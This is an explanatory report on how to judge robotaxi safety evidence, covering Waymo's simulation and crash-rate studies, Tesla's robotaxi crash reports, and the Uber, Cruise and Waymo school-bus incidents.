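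Waymo started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing that the work was for Waymo. Waymo then left out crashes that didn't fit the test, for example because the road had changed or had a speed limit above 45 mph. In the remaining 72 crashes, Waymo's simulated car replaced one driver at a time, for a total of 91 simulations.

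In 52 of these, the car replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a car that stops at red lights will not cause a crash by running one. It is still a real benefit, because many people die in crashes that start that way.

In the other 39, the car had to respond to somebody else's mistake. It avoided 20 crashes without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early. In three, another vehicle hit it from behind, and the team judged that the car could have done nothing to prevent the crash. The remaining 16 conflicts called for hard braking or a swerve.

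The team used these 16 for the comparison. The model driver took over from Waymo's system as each conflict began, at the same speed and in the same place. Its reaction time came from recordings of real drivers in crashes and near misses. It could brake in a straight line, or brake and swerve to either side, and the team counted whichever worked best.

| Outcome in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's system | Model driver |
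|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Intersection crashes avoided, out of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on crashes avoided, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The system had two fewer crashes than the model, a difference that could easily be chance. The injury results are somewhat stronger evidence. In all six conflicts where the system, the model or both crashed, someone had turned left across the car's path, and the risk of serious injury was lower with the system each time, mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of the six, the model had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

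Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The simulations left out most other traffic, so a swerve could not cause a second crash. They used a single reconstruction of each crash, although the records were often incomplete. They also didn't include broken parts. The model's reaction time depends on when the danger became apparent, which Waymo's staff marked by hand. If they marked it slightly late, the model would react late too.

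The study supports only the claim that, in a simulator, Waymo's system handled other people's dangerous mistakes at least as well as a very good human driver would have. The published figures match those in a 2022 version of the paper, which tested the software then in service on a Chrysler minivan. Applying them to Waymo's current cars would require evidence that the newer system performs as well.

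### Checking the simulator

A company has to show that its simulator gives roughly the results that real driving would. The obvious way is to run the same test in both. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo did this before it launched driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo simulated more than 13,000 scenarios and repeated about 70 of them on a track. The track tests ran the same software and used soft dummies so that a collision would not hurt anyone.

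The simulator had to pass two checks. It had to produce at least as many collisions as the track did, and in most runs the simulated car had to be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, which would mean that it had braked no earlier. Both checks favour a simulator that overstates the risk, which is the safer kind of error in a safety test. But the first check compares only totals, so a simulator could pass even if it produced five false collisions and missed four real ones. The method also works only with soft targets, while 52% of the scenarios involved other vehicles.

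Waymo also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, and the collision scores rarely changed by more than 1.5%. This shows that the simulator's results are consistent, but not that they are accurate, since a simulator that always made wet roads too grippy would also give consistent results.

End-to-end systems make this work harder. With a layered stack, engineers can skip the cameras and feed the planning software its list of objects directly. An end-to-end network may accept only raw sensor data, so the simulator has to generate realistic images of every cyclist, shadow and wet road. The network might react to a flaw in those images that no human would notice. Engineers can check for this by recreating a real drive in the simulator, running the network on both the real and the artificial images, and comparing the paths it plans. If the paths differ much, the simulated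 results are weak evidence of how the network will drive on real roads. Kusano and colleagues found that results depended heavily on realistic sensor data, even with their own system, and they recommend that anyone who relies mainly on artificial scenes validate the simulated sensors first.

### How the choice of scenarios can flatter a system

A pass rate means very little until the company explains how it chose the scenarios. Suppose a system avoids 99% of crashes in easy conflicts and 50% in hard ones. On a test set with 900 easy conflicts and 100 hard ones, it scores 94%. With 500 of each, it scores about 75%. Kusano and colleagues point out that Waymo doesn't weight its scenarios by how often they happen on the road, so its results do not predict crash rates.

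Waymo partly avoids the problem by giving its system and the model driver the same scenarios. It also requires the system to match the model separately in each of 35 groups, so that good results with cars can't make up for bad ones with pedestrians. However, the comparison favours situations that are difficult for humans. Kusano and colleagues see little need to include many scenarios that the model driver would easily pass, because they expect the system to pass them too. Yet a machine's peculiar mistakes would appear in situations that an attentive person handles easily, such as a gap in a row of cones or a stopped school bus. Waymo uses other methods to find such failures, including hazard analysis and large-scale replays, so a reader should ask for those results too.

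Developers can also tailor software to its tests without meaning to. If engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes a fixed set of scenarios, its score will improve faster than its driving. Schwall and colleagues avoided a version of this mistake when they simulated what would have happened without the operators. They used the software that had been in the car at the time, because engineers had already used those events to improve the newer version. A company can guard against the problem by keeping some scenarios secret from its developers or by letting an outsider write them.

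### Why disengagement counts mislead

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during a supervised test. Most disengagements have nothing to do with danger, although developers and journalists have often treated more miles per disengagement as a sign of a better system. Schwall and colleagues report that only a tiny fraction were for safety reasons, and that in more than 99.9% of cases, simulation showed the car would not have touched anything if the operator had not intervened.

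The count also depends on what the company includes. Waymo counted every switch to manual driving, while some California rules covered only certain safety-related ones, so the same drives could produce very different scores. A company can improve its score and make its system look safer by testing on easier roads, or by telling operators to wait longer before they take over, although waiting longer makes the tests more dangerous.

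Individual disengagements are still valuable, because each one shows a situation that worried a trained person, and a replay can estimate what the car would have done next. If a company publishes how many of its disengagements would likely have ended in a collision, and explains how it simulated them, that is far more useful to the public than the total number of disengagements.

### Dangers nobody has thought of

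Test drives soon reveal common problems, and engineers fix them. The remaining risk comes increasingly from rare problems, and there may be very many of them.

Imagine 1,000 different hazards that the system can't handle, such as a horse on a motorway at night or a mattress that falls off a van in a tunnel. If a car meets each of them once in 100 million miles, it meets one of the 1,000 every 100,000 miles. During a test programme of 10 million miles, the cars would meet about 95 of them. Fixing all 95 perfectly would remove less than a tenth of the risk, because 905 would remain and the cars would still meet one every 110,000 miles. If one such encounter in 1,000 killed somebody, these remaining hazards alone would cause about one death per 110 million miles, nearly the current human rate.

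These numbers are invented, and no one knows the true ones. But Waymo's experience suggests that a careful list can miss a lot. Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launch, its staff reviewed 419 simulated collisions from supervised driving in which the car had to respond to somebody else. The scenario library did not cover 106 of them, about a quarter. Many involved ordinary situations, such as vehicles leaving driveways or parking spots in unexpected ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios. A reader should ask how that share changes over time, because a decline is one of the few signs that a list is becoming complete.

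As with Aurora's helicopter, a car that slows down for any object it cannot identify may handle both the horse and the mattress. Tests of general caution can therefore be more useful than another thousand variations on a familiar crash.

### What an update does to old evidence

The rule of three assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same for all N miles. Developers change their software often, so strictly speaking the count should restart with each update. But that would penalise a company for fixing a fault, and a company that updates its cars every month could never prove anything about deaths.

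Strigini and his colleagues start instead from how confident people were before the cars drove, and ask how much the driving should add to that confidence. Suppose, for example, that a system is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 5, and that it then drives 50 million miles without a death.

| Confidence that the system is good, before the miles | Confidence after them |
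|---|---|
| 10% | 51% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same clean record leaves one person nearly certain that the system is good and another undecided, depending on what the design work and earlier tests had already shown. Suppose the company then installs an update, and its engineers think there is a 5% chance that it has turned a good system into a bad one. Someone who was 99% confident in the system should now be 94% confident. The miles driven before the update are still strong evidence, but confidence can't rise above 95% until the new version has a record of its own.

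Arguments about reusing old evidence are mostly about how large that 5% should be. Supporters of reuse point out that many updates leave most of the system unchanged. A new map of one street, for example, does not affect the brakes or the lidar. Developers can also run the old and new versions on the same scenarios and look for differences, which is why Waymo keeps a fixed library of them.

The case against counting an earlier version's road mileage toward an updated one is strongest for learned models, since retraining a model to handle cones may change how it treats cyclists. Comparing the two versions on a library of known scenarios does not show that the old mileage still applies. Long road mileage is valuable mainly because it includes situations that nobody listed, and the library used to approve the update lacks those.

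Even a change that the tests catch can be hard to judge. When Kusano and colleagues compared one release with the version before it, the new one had more simulated collisions with pedestrians crossing in front of the car. The new version braked earlier and harder, whereas the old one had braked lightly and passed close by. Waymo decided that the new behaviour was more cautious and that the release still met its criteria, so it did no further testing. That may have been the right decision, but it required someone to discount a worse score.

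How much of the old evidence still counts depends on what changed. After a small, clearly contained repair, it seems reasonable to keep most of it if the company repeats the tests the repair could affect. After a retrained driving model or a new set of sensors, the miles driven before the change mainly show that the company knows how to build a good system. In that case, the company should release the new version to a few cars first and report their miles separately.

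## Weighing crash rates on public roads

After a release, a fleet drives through ordinary traffic with no human driver to prevent a crash, so its crash record is direct evidence about the system. Waymo, which has by far the longest such record, counts 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) through June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. Six months earlier, at 170.7 million miles, the reported reductions were 92% and 82%.

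A crash rate is crashes divided by miles, but companies and police forces count different things as crashes, and most companies publish few or no mileage figures.

### What companies must report

Most American data on these crashes come from a standing order NHTSA first issued in 2021. It requires named companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies must also report lesser crashes involving these systems each month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other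 vehicle was involved, or if the automated car struck the other vehicle.

The $1,000 threshold dates from June 2025. Before then, companies had to report almost any contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites, for example, a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. A crash total that covers periods before and after the change therefore mixes two definitions of a crash.

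NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may report more crashes than another simply because it runs more vehicles over many more miles. The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage or fleet size, and the agency designed it to give early warning of defects, not to compare crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ (2026)* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types with that of human drivers. This method works for every company that files reports, but it can't show how often a company's cars crash.

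### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers developed the benchmark in a series of papers. They start with police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles, and they leave out freeways because nearly all of Waymo's driverless miles have been on surface streets.

The comparison also uses the same outcomes on both sides. It counts crashes, regardless of fault, in which anyone reported an injury, an airbag went off, or someone was seriously hurt or killed. The worst injury to anyone in the crash determines its category, whether that person was in the Waymo, in another car or on foot.

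They also count vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then hits another car has done no worse than they have. If an analyst compared its rate with one crash per 200 miles, the robotaxi would look twice as dangerous as the human drivers.

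NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises the human injury rate by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

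The last adjustment gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. This matters a great deal in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and his co-authors at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found a rate of 1.27 for human drivers in the wider urban area. Correcting that for unreported crashes gives about 1.87, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark but only 64% below the corrected IIHS rate.

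Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer for San Francisco, since the company's cars spend much of their time on crowded city streets and the wider area includes many suburbs. But the 90% figure depends heavily on a statistical model. In Phoenix, the IIHS rate with the same correction is almost identical to Waymo's benchmark, so the 71% reduction there is better supported.

### A comparison worked step by step

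Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than its benchmark, a reduction of 94.82%. That implies its cars had 3 such crashes, against about 58 for human drivers over the same miles.

Three is a small number, and luck could have made it lower than usual. Statisticians treat counts of rare, independent events as following a Poisson distribution. If the true average for this much driving is λ, the chance of seeing exactly k crashes is

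P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

To find the highest plausible average, they look for the λ at which 3 or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 8.77

The lowest plausible average is about 0.62, the λ at which 3 or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The two limits form a 95% confidence interval.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
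| Observed crashes | | 3 |
| Expected crashes at the human rate | | 58 |
| Ratio | 3 ÷ 58 | 0.05 |
| Lower limit of the ratio | 0.62 ÷ 58 | 0.01 |
| Upper limit of the ratio | 8.77 ÷ 58 | 0.15 |
| Reduction | 1 minus the ratio | 95%, with a range of 85% to 99% |

The interval accounts for chance but not for an error in the benchmark. But the benchmark would have to be more than six times the true rate to explain the whole difference, since 58 divided by 8.77 is 6.6. If it were twice the true rate, the reduction would still be about 90%, with a lower limit of 70%.

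Late police reports could also change the result. Waymo counts a serious injury only after it has obtained the police report, and until then lists the crash as "unknown". In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported a 94% reduction at 220 million miles. The 92%, 94% and 95% figures all fit a total of three serious-injury crashes, so Waymo appears to have had no more in its latest 100 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 20. But Waymo may still lack police reports for some recent crashes. If three more turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to about 90%.

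Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. The Los Angeles figure is strong evidence that its cars are safer, because human drivers would have had about ten such crashes there. The Atlanta figure is weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had only about two, and cars no safer than human drivers would still have had roughly a 15% chance of having none.

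### Who gets hurt

A lower total could hide added danger to people outside the car, so the breakdown by crash type is important. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
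| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |

Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are all much safer around robotaxis than around human drivers. Rear-end crashes fall the least, probably because a robotaxi can do little about the driver behind it. In 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the other driver hit the Waymo.

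### Why deaths are harder to judge

Fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles may be too few to compare fatal crash rates. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on comparable roads, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national rate of about 1 death per 100 million miles, partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts as two vehicles.

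Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles through 2024 that the IIHS team examined. Human drivers would have had about one over that distance, so a fleet with the human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, so Waymo could show an improvement at 95% confidence only if its cars had been in no more than one. Even if their true rate of fatal crashes were 80% lower than human drivers', they would have only about a two-in-three chance of a count that low. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, so it doesn't report deaths separately.

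Its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, however, so at most three of Waymo's crashes were fatal, half the human number of six. That difference could easily be luck, so the record suggests, but doesn't prove, that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. The estimate also covers only city streets and can't be applied to freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

### Insurance claims

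The reinsurer Swiss Re instead used third-party liability claims, which people make when they hold a driver responsible for damage or injury. These claims are better evidence of responsibility than police reports, because a crash in which someone else hits a robotaxi may lead to no claim against Waymo.

In the first study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A second study, over about 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car. This largely answers the worry that a new robotaxi looks good only because it is being compared with old cars.

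Waymo took part in both studies. Gode, Chen and Victor, three of the first study's six authors, also co-wrote Waymo's own crash papers. The Swiss Re results therefore add a second source of data but don't come from a fully independent team.

### An independent count

The IIHS researchers used their own judgement instead of Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. They took 1,692 federal records on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads or under manual control, or that were not really crashes, which left 736. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

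Of these, 64 were driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a range of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The judgements are subjective, but the team counted every "maybe" against the automated cars, and two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a rate 4% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes and is almost worthless as evidence. The study also found a cyclist crash rate 19% above the human one, but this was based on just three crashes, and the plausible range ran from 62% lower to more than three times higher. Waymo's later figures are better evidence on cyclists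 because they cover far more miles.

### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. By mid-March, one commentator had counted 15 reported crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 53,000 miles. The cars drove many of those miles with a monitor on board, so this rate was a poor guide to how they drive alone.

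Federal data now allow a better estimate. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by Brad Munchen, counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 through September 2026, 19 with a monitor and 24 without. Munchen estimates that the cars drove nearly 2 million miles without a monitor, which gives about 12 crashes per million miles, or one every 83,000 miles. With only 24 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 18 per million miles.

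This doesn't show that the robotaxis are worse than human drivers, despite the newsletter's title. At the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, people would have had about eight crashes over the same distance. Tesla's cars did at least as well if eight or fewer of their 24 crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report, but much worse if most were. Somebody would have to read all 24 descriptions to find out.

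Munchen also stresses that driverless crashes surged from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet was growing quickly too. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports that by late July Tesla had driven customers only 380,000 miles without a monitor. Most of the 2 million miles therefore came in August and September, and the crash rate may have fallen, from at least 16 per million miles to around 10. This is uncertain because the two mileage figures may not measure quite the same thing and the numbers of crashes are small.

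On an earnings call on 22 July, Tesla's head of AI claimed "zero notable incidents" in those 380,000 miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Federal reports, however, list six driverless crashes in May and June alone. Perhaps none of them was notable, but nobody outside Tesla can check the claim unless the company defines "notable".

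A remote operator was driving the car in five of the 43 crashes, three of which happened after the monitors began to leave. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own before the operator took over. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged each time. Munchen found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. These crashes should count when judging the whole service, which depends on remote operators, though someone judging only Tesla's software might leave them out.

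Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab, which has no steering wheel in its driverless form, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened during driverless operation, at no more than about 8 km/h, while both crashes with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board. Without the Cybercab's own mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate from these figures.

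### Redacted crash reports

Each federal report includes a short narrative of what happened. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for the narrative, the software version and whether the car was within its operating domain. For a long time Tesla used this to keep its narratives from the public.

A report without a narrative may show that a car travelling at 10 mph hit a cyclist, but not whether the car turned across her path or she rode into its side. Readers also cannot check whether an update fixed a fault if the software version is hidden, or whether the car was somewhere it should not have been if the operating domain field is hidden.

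Tesla told a federal court in 2025 that releasing such details would help competitors judge each version of its system. That is a plausible reason to protect a version number, but a weak reason to hide which way a car was turning. At least some of Tesla's robotaxi narratives have since become readable. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one about a car in Dallas that drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near a work zone in September 2026. One of its two riders reported seeking medical care. The federal table lists this as a crash with a fixed object that led to hospital treatment, so a reader who saw only the table would probably imagine a quite different event.

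Crash records for Tesla's driver-assistance systems are still partly secret. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes from federal filings and questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted records.

### Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" statistics

US senators challenged Tesla's safety statistics for Full Self-Driving in June 2026. In November, according to Munchen, Tesla was still promoting the system as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

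Even if the arithmetic is right, part of that result is due to the supervising humans. They also choose when to switch the system on and may drive the hardest stretches themselves.

The mix of roads matters too. City streets made up 42% of the system's miles in Tesla's October 2026 report, up from 36% a year earlier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that city driving produces three times as many crashes per mile as highway driving, and that ordinary drivers do 70% of their miles in the city. A system exactly as safe as they are on each kind of road would then appear 23% safer overall, just because it does more of its driving on highways. That is far less than a ninefold difference, so the mix of roads can't explain the whole claim, but human supervision might explain much of the rest.

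Tesla's critics can also misuse raw numbers. In the first nine months of 2026, airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems rose to 414 on city streets and 536 on highways, each more than double the year before. The increase shows worse driving only if crashes grew faster than miles driven. Munchen argues that they did, which is a reason to ask Tesla for its full data.

### Doubts about Waymo's record

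Waymo employees built the benchmark, classified the crashes and wrote most of the papers. An outsider can check much of this work, because Waymo publishes its mileage, the federal report number of each crash and the category it assigned. The IIHS count and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) gave similar results by other methods. The paper found that driverless Waymos in San Francisco had a lower crash rate than human drivers, and that supervised test cars there crashed about as often as human Uber drivers.

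The mileage still comes from Waymo alone. The difference that IIHS found would disappear only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the miles it claims. That seems very unlikely for a company that regulators watch closely, but a federal rule requiring mileage reports would remove the doubt.

A second concern is that Waymo chooses where it drives. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to its reliance on urban roads it has mapped in advance. The benchmark partly addresses this by leaving out freeways and using human crashes from the same districts, but it can't match every condition. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of human crashes, which suggests that Waymo's cars spent more of their time on slow streets. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27% for human drivers. If its cars work more at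 night, when crash rates are higher, a benchmark that ignores the time of day is harder for Waymo to beat. These adjustments don't help predict how the cars would do in snow, which Waymo's five cities rarely get.

Many robotaxis also drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are in them to get hurt. The robotaxi was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study. But empty seats can't account for most of the improvement, because an airbag goes off whether or not anybody is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

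The fleet has also changed, and Waymo pools the miles of all its software and hardware versions, so a bad update might barely affect the total. If injury crashes had doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 per million miles during the 100 million miles of early 2026, the reduction over the whole record would have fallen only from 84% to about 78%. In fact it stayed at 82% through three successive releases, so the latest miles must have been about as safe as the earlier ones. This is good evidence about the fleet as a whole, but it can't rule out a problem in a new vehicle model that has driven only a few million miles, and Waymo's public tables don't separate the models.

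Crash statistics also leave out near misses. If a robotaxi pulls out in front of a cyclist and she swerves in time, the record shows only another safe mile. NHTSA declined in May 2026 to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. Over hundreds of millions of miles, this matters less for common dangers, since a car that keeps forcing cyclists to swerve will eventually hit some of them. It matters more for rare and deadly dangers, where a near miss may be the only warning. Crash rates would not have revealed that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses, for example, because the cars hit no children. Companies can count such events themselves, as Waymo did when Schwall and colleagues simulated the contacts that its operators had prevented.

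### What a strong record proves without a safety case

A good crash record can persuade someone who has never seen the company's safety case and doesn't trust its engineers. They can use it to forecast crashes without a theory of how the software works. Waymo's cars have had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If the cars, cities and support staff stay much the same, the next 10 million miles should bring about seven such crashes, probably between two and twelve. Human drivers would have about 38 over the same distance.

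The forecast weakens when something important changes. Waymo's record on city streets gives some reason to think that its engineers could also build a good freeway system, but it includes little driving at 65 mph. A safety case would have to fill that gap with tests and analysis. It would have to do the same for any company's first driverless mile, because managers must decide whether to launch before a driverless record exists.

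A crash record also can't establish that the remaining risk is acceptable. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't by itself make a service "safe". The total can't show whether one easily fixed fault caused several of the roughly 183 injury crashes behind Waymo's figures. A city that has only the crash record would have good grounds to let Waymo's current service continue, but it would need other evidence before allowing the same cars onto an icy freeway.

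## Checking the safety case against what went wrong later

A safety case contains a prediction of how a system will behave, so after a serious incident an outsider can compare part of that prediction with what happened. Uber, Cruise and Waymo have all had such incidents, but none has published a full safety case, so the comparison has to rely on the companies' public claims and filings and on investigators' work.

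### Uber and the operator who was meant to brake

In 2017 Uber was testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, with human operators at the wheel. At a press event that year, the operators said the sensors were good at anticipating jaywalkers, especially in the dark, and could stop the car before a human saw them. If the software made a mistake, the operator was supposed to take over.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road, away from any crosswalk. It was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

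The car was travelling at 43 mph and detected her about six seconds before the impact, when she was 115 metres away. At that speed a car can stop in about 27 metres once the brakes are on. But the software labelled her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. Each label came with a different predicted path, and the software discarded her earlier movements whenever the label changed, so it failed to predict that she would keep walking into the car's lane. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, found that Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. By the time the software determined that the car had to brake hard, she was only about 25 metres away. To avoid erratic stops, Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while the software was driving and relied on the operator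 to brake, but the software didn't warn the operator in time to act.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. Police reviewed footage from a camera facing her and counted 166 downward glances in the last 22 minutes, totaling 31% of that time. Her phone was streaming a television show. Uber had earlier put two people in each car. When it cut this to one, some employees warned managers that a person alone would struggle to stay alert through hours of monotonous driving. A company spokesman said the second person had been there to handle data, not for safety.

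The claim about jaywalkers failed, and so did the assumption that an operator would catch the software's mistakes. Uber could easily have tested that assumption by reviewing footage from the cameras already recording its operators, but the NTSB found that managers rarely did. In 2019 the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

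The first official account was wrong. Tempe's police chief watched the onboard video and called the collision "unavoidable", but three months later her department called it "entirely avoidable".

Uber stopped testing in Arizona and let its California permit lapse, then resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but that finding is not evidence that the company's argument for testing was sound. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

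By 2020 Uber had published a safety case framework. Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving division in January 2021, has a framework with the same top claim and five branches. Uber's framework covered the organisation as well as the software, which was a sensible response to the NTSB's findings. But the public couldn't tell from it, or from any framework, whether operators now watched the road. Uber sold the division before launching a driverless service, so there is also no driverless record to compare with the framework.

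### Cruise and the stop that caused an injury

In 2023 Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, called humans terrible drivers in newspaper advertisements. It also reported that its cars had been in far fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact, and the car began to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph, and she suffered serious injuries.

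The failed claim concerned the minimal risk condition, or stable stop. Pulling over after a minor bump is sensible because it clears the lane. In this crash the safest action was to stay still, but the software had misclassified the collision and didn't recognise that someone was under the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

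This failure would barely show up in a crash count, which would include one injury crash started by somebody else whether or not the car then dragged the victim. To find the problem in advance, engineers would have had to test what the car did in the seconds after a collision. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that the cars would remain stopped after this kind of crash.

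### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise told reporters about the other driver and showed some of them video that ended when its car first stopped. The next day, Cruise met several regulators, including NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Its employees tried to play the full video, but poor internet connections interrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise's first written crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

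The law firm's report, published in January 2024, blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive anyone, and said they had meant the video to show what happened without their explaining it. Cruise accepted a harsher account that November, when it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

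The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the danger and the company's misrepresentations, and Cruise soon paused driverless operations nationwide. It later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 as a criminal fine and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. It reportedly settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had already cost GM billions, so the crash was probably only part of the reason. Still, Cruise could fix the software fault within weeks, while the omission gave regulators a reason to doubt everything else the company told them.

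### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo traced its trouble with this rule to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses, and the new release changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do. Each was reasonable separately, but in combination they sometimes led the software to treat a waiting car as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

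The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September. That same day, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to students getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already occurred.

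Waymo's monitoring was also working. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses, found the fault and wrote a fix. Waymo installed it on all its driverless cars between 5 and 17 November.

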